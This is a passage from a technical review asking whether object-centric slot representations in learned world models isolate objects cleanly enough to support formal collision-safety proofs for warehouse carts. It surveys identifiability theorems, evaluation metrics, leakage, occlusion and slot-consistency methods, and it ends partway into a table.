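Mansouri and colleagues handle the switches by matching objects explicitly between images. Their theorem recovers more than the others do, but it needs more supervision. Training uses pairs of images in which one property of one object has changed by an offset δ, and the encoder learns to make the second encoding equal to the first plus δ. Each property is then identified up to its order in the list, a scale and a constant. Because all objects share one encoder, what it learns from a change to one object also applies to the others. Five carts with two coordinates each therefore need only two kinds of change instead of ten.

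The table compares the assumptions. "Per object" means that each slot is an invertible function of one object's variables.

| Theorem | What may affect one pixel | What training must contain | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brady and colleagues, 2023 | One object | All joint states | Per object |
| Lachapelle and colleagues | Several objects, whose effects add up | A connected set of joint states | Per object; decoder also right on new combinations |
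| Wiedemer and colleagues | One object | A convex set with every state of each object | Per object, also on new combinations |
| Brady and colleagues, 2024 | Several objects, with sums and simple products | A connected set with a further condition on its shape | Per object; new combinations if the model meets the conditions there too |
| Mansouri and colleagues | One object | Image pairs with one changed property | Each property, up to scale and constant |

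The third column matters for collisions because the 2023 theorem requires joint states in which both carts occupy the same place, which real carts never do. The theorem needs a convex set of states, meaning one that contains every point between any two of its members. If the training data includes cart 1 at 2 metres with cart 2 at 4 metres, and also the reverse, the set must include both carts at 3 metres.

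A weaker requirement is that the set of joint states be connected. An open floor meets it because carts can drive around each other. In a straight aisle they cannot, so if the training data contain both orders of two carts, the joint states form two separate regions, and slot 1 may hold cart 1 in one region and cart 2 in the other. Engineers can avoid this by training on a single order.

### The assumptions on a real floor

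Occlusion violates most of these conditions. When cart 2 partly covers cart 1, some of cart 1's pixels disappear although cart 1 has not moved. Lachapelle and colleagues explain that an additive decoder cannot reproduce this, and removed all images with occlusion from their two-ball data. Occlusion violates the conditions of the 2023 theorem because the pixels along the border depend on both carts.

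The products allowed at order 2 do not solve the problem in general. Let m(x2) be the share of a pixel that cart 2 covers and a(x1) the brightness that cart 1 gives it. The pixel's value then includes the product m(x2) · a(x1). Order 2 allows this product only if both factors are linear, but m(x2) is not linear because it rises from 0 to 1 over a short distance and then stays at 1.

A completely hidden cart violates the invertibility condition, just as it violates FactoRL's assumption that every image reveals the full state. Video models can carry information over from earlier frames. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026) tested this on 53 computer-generated videos in which an object vanishes behind another and returns. The method's mask score over the whole video was 71.3, compared with 69.1 and 47.4 for two other methods. So memory can help a slot find its object again, but the invertibility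 condition still fails. In *iSEE* (2026), which also follows hidden objects, a slot can switch to a similar-looking object while its own is hidden.

Shadows, reflections and transparent materials also make a pixel depend on two objects. If cart 1 casts a shadow on cart 2, the shaded pixels change when either cart moves. Diffuse lighting and a camera pointed straight down would remove much of the shadow and occlusion, so engineers can make a warehouse fit the assumptions more closely than a street scene would.

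The theorems also fix the number of objects in advance, but that number can change, for example when a cart leaves through the loading door. Lachapelle and colleagues do not include a varying number of objects in their analysis, and *iSEE* uses a fixed number of slots for each dataset.

Practical models also violate the theory's conditions on latent size, since they usually have more latent numbers than the scene has variables. Slot-MPC, for example, uses 128 per slot, while a cart may need only its position, heading and speed. The extra room allows constructions like the one in which slot 1 carries a spare copy of x2. Engineers could cut the slots down to the right size only if they knew that size beforehand, and a slot that is too small cannot hold everything about its object.

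Large slots can also lose information. *Lost in the Slots* (2026) found that averaging an image encoder's patch features over each object gave better results than slots, and that adding slots did not consistently improve results. This suggests that trained slots are not fully invertible, though the lost information may be about texture, which a collision proof does not need.

Finally, the usual slot decoders are not additive. Their masks must sum to one at every pixel, so each slot affects how the others appear. Lachapelle and colleagues regard their theorem as a partial explanation of why such models work.

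One condition of the theorems, that there are enough pixels to tell the variables apart, is easy to meet. By the formula in *Interaction Asymmetry*, five carts with two coordinates each require at least 85 observed numbers at order 2, and even a small camera image contains far more.

### What a verifier would gain

If the conditions held exactly, slots would have no leakage, and the model's coupling would match the real coupling. Suppose cart 1 reacts only to itself and cart 2, according to the rule next x1 = F(x1, x2). The slots then follow

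next z1 = h_1( F( h_1⁻¹(z1), h_2⁻¹(z2) ) )

Slot 1 depends only on slots 1 and 2. Sparse coupling between carts therefore stays sparse between slots, and independent disturbances on different carts stay independent. The small tables, pairwise checks and contracts described earlier would keep their structure.

The slots would not preserve distances. Suppose a cart's position x runs from 0 to 10 metres and its slot stores z = 2^x, which the theorem allows because the function is smooth and invertible. If engineers divide the range of z, from 1 to 1,024, into 100 equal cells, the first cell covers 3.5 metres of floor and the last covers 1.4 centimetres. Two carts in the first cell may be far apart, while two carts near the other end may be touching and still fall in different cells.

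The safe set changes shape too. "The carts stay at least one metre apart" becomes

| h_1⁻¹(z1) − h_2⁻¹(z2) | ≥ 1

and the theorems do not determine h_1 or h_2. The two functions may even differ, in which case equal slot values do not mean equal positions. With two coordinates, a slot may also rotate and bend the floor plan. The braking-distance certificate and the error bounds for discretization both use distances, so engineers have to carry them through the same unknown functions.

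Engineers could measure those functions by driving carts to surveyed positions and recording the slots. Slot identifiability would greatly reduce this work because each h depends on only one cart, so they could calibrate the carts one at a time. Five carts with 100 cells each would take 500 positions. If a slot might also depend on other carts, a reading taken with those carts in one arrangement might not hold in another, and the five carts have 10^10 joint arrangements.

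This calibration also needs a bound on how fast position changes with the slot value, which the per-object theorems do not provide. Without one, a smooth function could bend sharply between two surveyed positions. The result of Mansouri and colleagues would remove this difficulty, because if a slot stores z = λx + c, two surveyed positions per coordinate determine λ and c, and equal-sized cells in the slot correspond to equal-sized cells on the floor.

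All of these guarantees require zero reconstruction error, and the 2023 theorem also requires zero contrast. Training a real network only makes these quantities small, and the theorems do not bound how much leakage a small error permits. The error is also an average, so it can be small despite rare failures.

Before relying on a theorem, a verifier would have to check its premises about both the network and the world. Engineers can guarantee a few of the premises about the network by design, for instance by building the decoder as a sum. Inspecting the network cannot confirm premises about the world, such as whether any pixel depends on two carts, but in a simulated warehouse engineers can examine the rendering program.

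## Do trained slots isolate objects?

The theorems do not establish how well a trained network's slots isolate objects, so researchers have to measure it. Most do this on still images or single video frames where they know the true objects.

The measurements cover three properties that papers often treat as one: whether a slot's mask covers its object, whether the slot contains all of the object's properties, and whether it contains nothing about other objects. A slot with a perfect mask of cart 1 might still contain the exact positions of carts 1 and 2, or only the colour of cart 1.

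FG-ARI and mBO assess only the masks. To find out what a slot contains, researchers freeze the network and train a probe, a small predictor that estimates a property from the slot's numbers. The usual score is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the probe) / (variance of the property)

R² is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average. For a cart that is equally likely to be anywhere along 10 metres, an R² of 0.99 means a typical error of 0.29 metres, and an R² of 0.66 means 1.7 metres. Probing slot 1 for the position of cart 1 tests whether the slot is complete, and probing it for the position of cart 2 tests for leakage.

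Many papers instead give one score for the whole latent state. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each true variable with one learned number, chooses the pairs that make the correlations as strong as possible, and averages them. The disentanglement score of DCI, another common measure, starts from probes that predict each true variable from all the learned numbers. For learned number i, let p_i be the list of shares of its contribution that go to each of the d variables. Its score is

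D_i = 1 − H(p_i) / log d

The entropy H is zero if the number helps predict only one variable and log d if it helps equally with all of them. DCI averages these scores, giving more weight to numbers that contribute more.

### How a high score can hide leakage

Suppose two carts move along a 10-metre line, their positions have equal variance and correlation ρ, and an encoder mixes them:

z1 = x1 + ε x2

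z2 = ε x1 + x2

For mixtures of this kind, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, derive the correlation between each position and its slot. With two carts, it equals the MCC:

MCC = (1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

For the DCI values in the table, a slot's contribution is the size of its coefficient in an exact linear probe.

| Mixing ε | Correlation ρ | MCC | DCI | Change in slot 1 when cart 2 crosses the floor |
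|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.56 | 1 metre |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.894 | 0.08 | 5 metres |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.989 | 0.08 | 5 metres |

With cells one metre wide, slot 1 can move by a whole cell while cart 1 stands still, even when the MCC is 0.995. Mixing is even harder to detect from the MCC when the carts' positions are correlated. Two carts that follow each other at a steady distance could easily have a correlation of 0.9, and the MCC is then 0.989 although half of every movement of cart 2 appears in slot 1. A linear probe that reads both slots together has an R² of 1 in all three rows, because it can undo the mixture.

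Probing slot 1 alone for cart 2 is the right kind of test, but its score is easy to misread. The R² in the first row is only 0.01, which looks negligible. But if the carts' positions had a correlation of 0.9, a slot 1 that encoded only cart 1 would still score 0.81, because cart 1's position roughly predicts cart 2's. A leakage probe therefore needs a baseline, which is how well the true state of cart 1 predicts that of cart 2.

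### Wrong scores for known encoders

Joshi and colleagues tested the measures on encoders they wrote as formulas instead of training. They knew exactly how clean each encoder was, so a wrong score had to come from the measure. Most of the tests used 1,000 samples and five or ten true variables.

| Measure | Scores that are too high | Scores that are too low |
|---|---|---|
| MCC | Up to 0.97 for a mixture of correlated variables; 1.0 when the encoder keeps only one variable; 0.83 for random numbers | 0.65 when ten numbers together store each variable |
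| DCI | 0.80 for a linear mixture with ten numbers per variable; 1.0 when the encoder drops variables | Near zero for mixtures that lose no information |
| R² | 1.0 for any invertible linear mixture | Below 1 when the encoder omits a variable that two others determine |

DCI can miss dropped variables because a variable that no learned number predicts has no weight in the average. Joshi and colleagues prove that the score tends to 1 with unlimited data if the encoder keeps some variables perfectly and discards the rest. They describe the corresponding experiment inconsistently, reporting a perfect score after the loss of nine variables out of ten in their opening summary but a steady decline in a later caption. R² does reflect the loss when the variables are independent, falling to about 0.1 when one in ten remains.

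Slots are prone to several of these errors because they usually have many more numbers than their object has variables. For example, a slot might store a cart's heading as a sine and a cosine, which loses no information but gives an MCC of about 0.85. With many numbers and few labelled images, some numbers also match the true variables by chance. Joshi and colleagues consider the MCC unreliable unless there are at least ten times as many samples as learned numbers. For a latent state of 512 numbers, such as Slot-MPC's, that means at least 5,120 images. They also recommend reporting a random encoder's score for comparison.

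A review of 62 papers on related kinds of representation learning found that 25 used the MCC, 9 used R² and 2 used DCI. The same study's tests use artificial encoders, so it remains unknown how many published scores for trained slots are wrong.

### Missing properties

*Lost in the Slots* measured how much information slots contain about their own objects in COCO's everyday photographs. With seven slots from FT-DINOSAUR, a linear probe predicted the object's category correctly in 49 per cent of cases, and its R² was 0.44 for horizontal position and 0.52 for vertical position. Averaging the image encoder's patch features over the slots' masks gave 61 per cent accuracy for category and R² values of 0.50 for horizontal position and 0.51 for vertical position. Because the masks were identical, the slots must have lost some category information or stored it in a form that a linear probe cannot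 read.

The results depend heavily on the number of slots. Using 64 slots in the same model raised the category score to 66 per cent and the horizontal R² to 0.65, and using 144 raised them to 69 per cent and 0.66. Patch averages still scored higher, at 78 per cent and 0.72. On a 10-metre floor, the 144-slot model would have a typical position error of about 1.7 metres.

### Split and duplicated objects

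Extra slots can also share an object. *SSR* (2026) reports that slot models still split objects across several slots, merge neighbouring objects into one, and produce masks that spill onto similar-looking background. If two slots both contain the position of cart 1, a verifier will treat the duplicate as a sixth cart that is always in collision with the first. If one slot describes the front of the cart and another the back, there may be no slot that gives the position of the whole cart.

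Separate scores for masks and contents can miss this, as Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, point out. A language model that reads all the slots may answer a question about an object correctly by using a slot that belongs to something else. Their combined score is

AwGA = average of [answer correct] × overlap(masks of the K most influential slots, true masks)

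Here K is the number of objects needed to answer the question, and a slot is influential if small changes to it strongly affect the answer. The score penalises a correct answer that comes from the wrong slot. It doesn't penalise a slot for containing another object's position if the answer doesn't use that information.

Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026), in *When Slots Compete*, try to repair split objects by merging slots. For each pair of slots, they compare the shares p_n and q_n of every image patch n that the two slots receive:

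overlap = Σ p_n q_n / Σ (p_n + q_n − p_n q_n)

The method replaces the two slots that overlap most with their weighted average, giving more weight to the slot that receives more of the image. It repeats this until no overlap exceeds a threshold based on the overlaps seen in training.

Merging slots while training the slot model DINOSAUR raised its mBO from 44.0 to 47.8 on Pascal VOC and from 42.4 to 48.4 on MOVi-C. Switching off surplus slots without combining their contents brought no improvement. Merging also doubled FG-ARI from 32 to 64 on MOVi-E, but Chatzisavvas and colleagues left that score out of their main results because it favours masks that lump objects together.

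The contents of the slots improved less than the masks. On Pascal VOC, the probe's R² for horizontal position rose only from 0.245 to 0.266. The method also merges slots based only on how much their attention maps overlap, so it could combine two carts parked side by side. The state given to the verifier would then be missing a cart, which is worse than having an extra one.

### Information about other objects

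Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022) ran an early large study of isolation, *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*. They trained 250 models, including Slot Attention and three other object-centric designs, on five sets of synthetic images. At test time, they gave one object in each scene a colour, shape or texture that the model had never seen. The new texture imitated Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*. They checked whether probes could still predict the properties of the other objects.

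Predictions for the unchanged objects were mostly unaffected. When Dittadi and colleagues instead altered the whole scene by cropping it, covering part of it or adding objects, the results varied greatly between models, and some predictions became much worse.

This is encouraging, but the study measured the average accuracy of probes, not changes in the slots. A slot can change without affecting a probe that has learned to ignore that change. The objects' properties were also independent in all five datasets, whereas carts that follow or avoid each other have correlated positions. *Slot-RAE* (2026) reports that strongly correlated objects can become entangled in a single slot.

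*GOLeWM* (Donninelli and Panizon, 2026) directly measures how well slots isolate objects in a world model used for planning. The model learns its slots and their dynamics together by predicting future slots and a summary of the scene instead of reconstructing images. In one of its tasks, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. Donninelli and Panizon trained the model three times and probed each of its four slots for the positions of both objects, using 2,800 frames to train the probes and 1,200 to test them. The table gives the correlation between the probes' estimates and the true positions.

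| Training run and slot | Pusher position | Block position |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1, pusher slot | 0.999 | 0.794 |
| Run 1, block slot | 0.682 | 0.999 |
| Run 2, pusher slot | 0.999 | 0.873 |
| Run 2, block slot | 0.688 | 0.999 |
| Run 3, one slot for both | 0.996 | 0.998 |

The slots are nearly complete, since a correlation of 0.999 would mean a typical error of about 13 centimetres on a 10-metre floor. They are much worse at isolating objects. In run 3, a single slot contains almost all the information about both positions, even though that run's training differed from the others only by chance. Run 3 also had the highest planning success of the three, at 98.3 per cent, so good planning is not evidence of isolation.

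Runs 1 and 2 are harder to interpret because the pusher is often near the block, and Donninelli and Panizon give no baseline for how strongly the two positions are correlated. The block slots contain the block's position almost exactly, and a linear probe predicts the pusher's position from them with a correlation of about 0.69, so the linear correlation between the two positions can hardly be higher than that. The pusher slots predict the block's position with correlations of 0.79 and 0.87. A strongly curved relation between the positions might explain part of the difference, but it seems more likely that information about the block leaks into the pusher slots.

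Leakage can also occur in a slot whose values barely vary. In run 2, the background slot accounted for less than 0.01 per cent of the variation across all slots, but a small nonlinear probe could still predict the pusher's position from it with a correlation of 0.97 and the block's with 0.99. An engineer who treated this slot as constant would miss information that the dynamics model receives and could amplify.

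Probes can only show that information is present. In *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, Meivar and Avidan (2026) instead intervened on the image, keeping an object's pixels and painting everything else grey. They then searched a large collection of unaltered photographs for the most similar object and counted the match as correct if it belonged to the same category.

When the object's surroundings were removed, accuracy with FT-DINOSAUR slots fell to 42.5 per cent of its value for the full image. With averages of the same encoder's features over the object's mask, it fell to 33.0 per cent. The slots retained a larger share only because their accuracy with the full image was 11.5 percentage points lower. Without the surroundings, the two methods were about equally accurate.

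Meivar and Avidan found that an object's description also changed when they replaced its surroundings with a different real scene instead of the grey background, which is unnatural and may itself disrupt the encoder. Small objects depended most on their surroundings. Across ten image encoders without slots, average accuracy fell to 20 per cent of its full-image value for the smallest third of objects and to 80 per cent for the largest third. A distant cart in a camera image would be in the smallest third.

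### Newer encoders and training objectives

*More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026) argues that no single slot can absorb the entire scene because slots compete for image patches. This competition does largely prevent one slot from taking all the patches, but each patch's features already combine information from across the image before the competition starts. A slot that receives only cart 1's patches may therefore still receive information about cart 2. Meivar and Avidan found that features depend on their surroundings in convolutional networks as well as transformers.

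There is better evidence that slot models can be improved. Singh and colleagues connected slot models to language models and tested them on questions about images. Replacing DINOSAUR's original image encoder, DINO, with its successor DINOv2 raised accuracy on one large benchmark from 58.4 to 63.8 per cent. Training StableLSD to reconstruct encoder features and edge directions as well as images raised its accuracy from 62.1 to 65.6 per cent. Using all 196 of DINOv2's patch vectors gave 71.2 per cent.

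*Lost in the Slots* reports less encouraging results for slots. On a test of finding objects described in words, switching from DINO to DINOv2 raised the score of patch features from 46.2 to 65.5. The best slot model built on DINOv2 scored 43.9, lower than the DINO patches. But the slot models compared there differ in more than their encoders, so Singh and colleagues' comparison within DINOSAUR is a better test of what a new encoder adds. Slots appear to gain from newer encoders, but less than patch features do.

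Neither study measured leakage. Meivar and Avidan's results give some reason for optimism. Without an object's surroundings, the largest DINOv2 encoder kept 67 per cent of its accuracy and a small DINO encoder only 32 per cent, though the two differ greatly in size as well as age. Meivar and Avidan also trained a small additional network to keep an object's description stable when its surroundings were removed. This reduced the dependence on surroundings and improved searches for specific objects by 3.6 to 11.9 points on one benchmark. They didn't apply it to slots, but the result suggests that training directly for isolation need not make a representation less useful.

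### Moving one object at a time

A verifier would want to know the most that one cart can affect another cart's slot. Let s and s′ be two joint states that differ only in the position of cart i. The worst leakage from cart i into slot j is

L(i, j) = maximum over all such s and s′ of ‖ z_j(s) − z_j(s′) ‖

In a simulated warehouse, engineers can render an image, move only cart 2, render a second image and compare cart 1's slot in the two. They have to match the slots between the images first, because Slot Attention may assign the carts to slots in a different order. Since cart 1's state hasn't changed, its slot should stay the same even if cart 2 now casts a shadow on it and changes its pixels.

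A slot that never changes would also pass this test, so engineers need to measure the smallest change in slot 1 when cart 1 moves by one cell. Leakage has to stay well below that value.

Bounds for single carts also limit their combined effect. Any rearrangement of carts 2 to 5 is a series of four moves, one cart at a time, so it changes slot 1 by at most

L(2, 1) + L(3, 1) + L(4, 1) + L(5, 1)

If each term is at most 5 per cent of a cell's width, the total is at most 20 per cent. A verifier could widen every transition of slot 1 by that margin instead of making the transitions depend on the other four carts.

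The maximum is difficult to establish. Five carts on 100 cells allow about 2.5 × 10^12 pairs of states that differ in one cart. If engineers test a million random pairs and find no excessive change, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three pairs in a million would fail, but that could still be more than seven million pairs. A deliberate search for bad pairs would find failures faster, but only a proof about the encoder could rule them all out.

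## Do slots stay clean when objects move and touch?

Comparing pairs of still images would miss failures that develop over time. Carts move close together in a collision, so the slots have to stay clean then. Each slot also has to keep representing the same cart from one frame to the next.

### Four failures and their effect on an abstraction

Suppose the abstraction gives each of the five slots its own 100 cells, each a metre wide, and lets a slot move only to a neighbouring cell in one step.

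When cart 2 comes near cart 1, cart 2's position may leak into slot 1. Engineers could widen slot 1's transitions to cover this, but they would have to widen them most when the carts are close, which is when a collision proof needs the most precision.

Two slots can also exchange carts, so that both carts seem to jump across the floor. This can be harmless if the only rule is against collisions, because the same cells are still occupied. An abstraction that records only how many carts are in each cell would not change. But an exchange breaks any contract about particular carts, such as "cart 1 stays behind cart 2". It also ruins speeds calculated from successive positions, since a jump of 5 metres in a tenth of a second would be calculated as 50 metres per second.

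If cart 2 passes in front of cart 1 and hides it, slot 1 may start tracking cart 2. Two slots then track cart 2, which causes a false alarm, and none tracks cart 1, so a third cart could hit cart 1 unnoticed.

Finally, prediction errors build up over a long rollout. If every step adds an error of at most δ and multiplies the existing error by at most L, the error after n steps is at most

δ (1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1))

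With δ = 1 centimetre, the bound reaches the width of a cell after 100 steps if L = 1, and after about 25 if L = 1.1. Contact tends to increase L, because a small difference in where one cart strikes another can change which way they move afterwards. New images correct the error for visible carts, so drift matters most for plans made far ahead and for carts hidden from the camera.

### A cube that changes before the arm touches it

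The most direct evidence about contact comes from DLPWM, a world model that uses particles instead of slots. Its particles store the same kinds of values as those in *Latent Particle World Models*. *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues, 2025) introduces DLPWM and compares it with DreamerV3 on a task where a simulated robot arm must lift a cube.

DLPWM and DreamerV3 predicted images 15 steps ahead about equally well, both with a perceptual error of 0.08. DLPWM reconstructed images slightly better, with an error of 0.038 compared with 0.05. But policies trained on DLPWM's particles did worse than DreamerV3. They learned to reach the cube in the first 100,000 steps, then struggled to grasp and lift it. This happened whether a graph network or a transformer combined the particles for the policy.

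To find out why, Ferraro and colleagues examined the latent states around 39 contacts between arm and object in 10 episodes. The object's position, size and appearance values changed noticeably in the ten frames after contact, as expected. They also changed in the ten frames before it, when the arm was near the object but not touching it.

This evidence is suggestive but thin, because Ferraro and colleagues used only two random seeds and present the link between these changes and the poor control as a hypothesis. They suggest smoothing out brief disturbances by giving the policy a moving average of each object's latent state, but they have not yet tested whether this improves control. Some of the early changes may also have a physical cause, because there are about four contacts per episode and an object could still be moving from one contact just before the next. SOLD learned to lift blocks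 with slots, so object-based models do not always fail at lifting.

### Contact should change a slot, but proximity should not

A defender of slots can reply that a change in the cube's slot during contact reflects physical coupling rather than leakage. When the gripper pushes the cube, the cube's position and speed change, so a representation that stayed the same would be wrong.

The reply explains the frames after contact but not those before it, because a cube at rest on a table does not react to a gripper that has not reached it yet. Before contact, the cause is more likely to be in the image. The approaching arm may leak into the cube's particle by covering part of the cube, casting a shadow on it, or entering the region that the particle describes.

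Slots are harder to judge for carts than for cubes because carts brake for each other. Cart 1 may slow down well before cart 2 reaches it, and slot 1 should then record the lower speed. A change in slot 1 while the carts are still apart is therefore a fault only if cart 1's true state is the same as it would have been without cart 2.

### Contact and occlusion with perfect inputs

Even with a perfect encoder, the dynamics model might handle contact badly. Liu and Chen (2026) studied the dynamics separately in *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* by giving their models object states from the simulator instead of images. They generated 900 two-object sequences, 300 each of free motion, collision and occlusion. A recurrent network, a small transformer and a simplified Dreamer-style dynamics model each saw eight frames, without actions, and predicted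 the next eight.

In the collision sequences, the objects were in contact for only 1.5 of 30 frames on average, so contact frames have little weight in a model's average error.

Liu and Chen trained linear probes on the models' hidden states. With positions and velocities as input, the probes identified the type of event perfectly for all three models and all three random seeds. In the Dreamer-like model, the probe's score for contact rose around the time of a collision, while its score for ordinary motion fell. Its score for object permanence, the persistence of an object out of sight, rose when an object disappeared.

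They then removed the direction associated with contact from the hidden state and measured how much worse the models predicted positions during contact. The mean squared error rose in all nine cases, by 0.0032 on average, whereas the models' error on the ordinary test set was at most 0.00025. Removing a random direction of matched size raised the error less than half as much. The result for hidden objects was weaker, because removing the object-permanence direction raised the error by 0.0071 but removing a random direction raised it even more.

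So the models seem to rely on information during contact that matters less in free motion. If larger models do the same, a verifier could not assume that results from free-motion tests hold for collisions, even with perfectly clean inputs. The study does not show whether slots would stay separate, because each model summarises both objects in one hidden state. It also does not cover the moment when a hidden object reappears, which fell outside the eight predicted frames.

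### Keeping a slot on the same object

Several methods train slots to stay on their objects across frames. Manasyan, Seitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots*, introduced SlotContrast, which adds the following loss for each slot i:

loss(i) = −log [ exp(sim(s_i(t−1), s_i(t)) / τ) / Σ exp(sim(s_i(t−1), s_other(t)) / τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two slots, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over all other slots in the same video and in the other videos of the training batch. The loss is low when a slot resembles its own previous value more than it resembles any other slot.

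On the 24-frame videos of MOVi-C, this raised the FG-ARI over the whole video from 49.7 to 69.3. The gain was smaller for objects that disappear completely and return. In 60 videos with such objects, their mBO rose from 16 to 21 per cent. Manasyan and colleagues report that the method still sometimes fails to find an object again after a long occlusion.

The loss also favours slots that change little, but a moving cart's slot has to change with the cart's position. *Dual-State Slot Attention* describes this as a conflict between reconstructing the current frame and preserving the object's identity in a single vector. It keeps two states per object, one for each purpose. *Internalizing Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning without Explicit Regularization* (2026) calls losses like SlotContrast's a workaround and separates static from dynamic channels instead. This separation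 could also help a verifier, which would need a grid only for the dynamic channels.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning*, measured how much of the difficulty comes from keeping each object in the same slot across frames. They compared SlotContrast with a method that finds the objects in every frame from scratch. On single frames of real YouTube videos, the two methods had almost the same adjusted Rand index (41.9 and 41.7). Over whole videos, SlotContrast scored 32.1, while the other method scored 12.1 because its slots kept exchanging objects.

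SlotContrast includes a learned module that predicts the slots for the next frame. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a copy of the previous slots, the consistency score rose slightly, to 33.0. A good consistency score is therefore not evidence that a model has learned how objects move.

Li and colleagues' own method pairs the slots of successive frames to minimize the total cosine distance between them. It scored 15.7 points higher than SlotContrast on the synthetic videos of MOVi-D and 2 points lower on the YouTube videos. They note that it cannot recover an object's identity after an occlusion. Five identical carts would also be difficult for it, because they differ only in position.

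### What happens to the slot of a hidden object

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *TSA*, explain why occlusion causes slots to exchange objects. Slot Attention updates every slot at every frame, whether or not its object is visible. Each update is a weighted mean, so it is full-sized even when the slot's attention weights are tiny. When an object is hidden, its slot's update comes from something else, and the slot drifts towards a visible object. When the hidden object returns, a different slot may represent it.

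Their method, Temporal Slot Activation (TSA), computes an activation α between 0 and 1 for each slot and frame:

new slot = α × (Slot Attention's update) + (1 − α) × (previous slot)

When α is near zero, the slot keeps its old value and the decoder does not use it. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on OVIS, a set of crowded real videos of up to 500 frames. The table gives IDF1 scores out of 100, which measure how well the detections agree with an assignment of each slot to one object for the whole video. SmoothSA is the strongest earlier method in this comparison.

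| Time the object was hidden | SlotContrast | SmoothSA | TSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.7 | 2.6 | 38.9 |
| 1 to 10 frames | 0.7 | 1.3 | 31.6 |
| 11 to 20 frames | 0.4 | 1.1 | 29.8 |
| More than 20 frames | 0.3 | 0.9 | 22.0 |

These results come from a single training run, but the improvement is very large. TSA's score is still far from perfect for objects that are never hidden, and it falls by almost half for those hidden longest. IDF1 also drops when objects are missed or masks are poor, so a score of 22 does not mean that 78 per cent of the slots switched. A warehouse of rigid carts should be easier than OVIS, but simpler videos do not guarantee a good score. On the short clips of MOVi-C, for example, TSA scored 32.7 and the best earlier method 33.1.

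Nguyen and colleagues want a hidden object's slot to stay the same, which preserves the object's identity but makes its recorded position wrong if the object moves. A cart moving at 2 metres per second and hidden for 20 frames, at ten frames per second, ends up 4 metres from the position in its frozen slot. For verification, a sound abstraction would have to treat every cell the hidden cart could have reached as possibly occupied, which leads to more false alarms the longer the cart is out of sight.

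### Longer rollouts and hidden objects in training

Consistent slots can make rollouts more accurate. Manasyan and colleagues trained a separate predictor, SlotFormer, on frozen slots and had it predict the last ten frames of MOVi-C videos from the first 14. The predicted masks had an FG-ARI of 63.8 with SlotContrast's slots and 50.7 with slots trained without the contrastive loss. On MOVi-E, where the camera moves, the scores were 70.5 and 70.6, so the contrastive loss didn't help. Mask accuracy over ten frames is also weak evidence of how far off a predicted position would be after hundreds of steps.

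Another approach makes the predictor learn interactions by hiding objects from it. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) removes the recent history of some slots during training, leaving only their earliest state to identify the missing objects. The predictor has to infer the removed history from the other slots.

The test used CLEVRER, a set of questions about videos of colliding objects. The model extended each video from 128 to 160 frames, and a second network used the slots to answer the questions. Some questions were counterfactual, such as what would happen without a certain object. Hiding four of the seven slots in training raised accuracy on these from 47.7 to 68.8 per cent. The right number to hide depended on the encoder. With a different encoder, accuracy was 41.1 per cent with no slots hidden, 60.2 per cent with two hidden and 34.1 per cent with four hidden.

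The method also improved planning on Push-T, the task of pushing a T-shaped block. A slot model with DINO-WM's predictor succeeded in 61 per cent of attempts. Nam and colleagues' architecture succeeded in 76 per cent when trained without hiding objects and 89 per cent when objects were hidden during training, close to the 91 per cent of DINO-WM with image patches. Training on interactions can therefore make up for much of the performance a predictor loses by using slots instead of patches.

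Hiding slots doesn't make them any cleaner, because Nam and colleagues freeze the encoder. Their theory assumes that each slot already matches an object. Hiding a slot also teaches the predictor to use anything that correlates with the missing object. If cart 1 usually follows the same route as cart 2, the predictor can learn to infer one cart's position from the other's, even if the carts never affect each other. Nam and colleagues accept that their method may find such links and do not claim to identify true causes. Each of these links would enlarge the transition tables.

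### Which changes first, the cart or its slot?

Hiding a slot changes the model's input, not the simulated world. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) change the world instead. They save the complete state of a simulator and run it forward twice, once with an action and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. Everything else is identical, including the random noise, so any difference between the two futures comes from the action. For each slot, they record the first frame in which the difference exceeds a threshold.

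The test used an artificial system of four objects that influence each other in a ring, plus three irrelevant variables. A model trained on the immediate responses identified the object that the action touched in 99.95 per cent of cases. A model that was only encouraged to send the action into few slots chose an irrelevant variable every time. The test does not show how learned slots behave, because its variables were already separate for each object.

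The same paired runs could settle the dispute about contact. Engineers would save a simulated state in which cart 1 stands still and cart 2 is some distance away. In one run cart 2 drives into cart 1, and in the other it stays where it is. They would encode both videos, match the slots, and record two times:

t_cart = first frame in which the true state of cart 1 differs between the runs

t_slot = first frame in which slot 1 differs by more than the proof can tolerate

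If t_slot is never earlier than t_cart, slot 1 responds to the contact and not to the approach, as defenders of slots would expect. If t_slot comes first, slot 1 leaks, and the gap between the carts at that moment shows how close they have to be for this to happen. The test also works for carts that brake early, because braking changes the true state of cart 1 and so makes t_cart earlier.

Repeating the runs with an overhead camera and diffuse light would show whether the leakage comes from shadows and occlusion. A variant in which cart 2 passes in front of cart 1 and drives on would show how often slots are swapped or lost.

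The slots also have to be clean during contact, when both the cart and its slot should change. To test this, engineers would take the true state of cart 1, including its speed, at each frame of the collision and render a short video in which cart 1 reaches the same state with cart 2 far away. If slot 1 has the same value in both videos, its change at contact reflects only what happened to cart 1. Any difference is leakage, and the largest difference over many collisions is the margin the abstraction would need for carts that touch.

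## What a proof built on learned slots would need

A proof needs other numbers besides the margin for carts that touch. To show from camera images that no two carts ever collide, engineers have to connect the pixels to that property in several steps, each with its own bound.

| Link in the proof | What the engineers have to establish |
|---|---|
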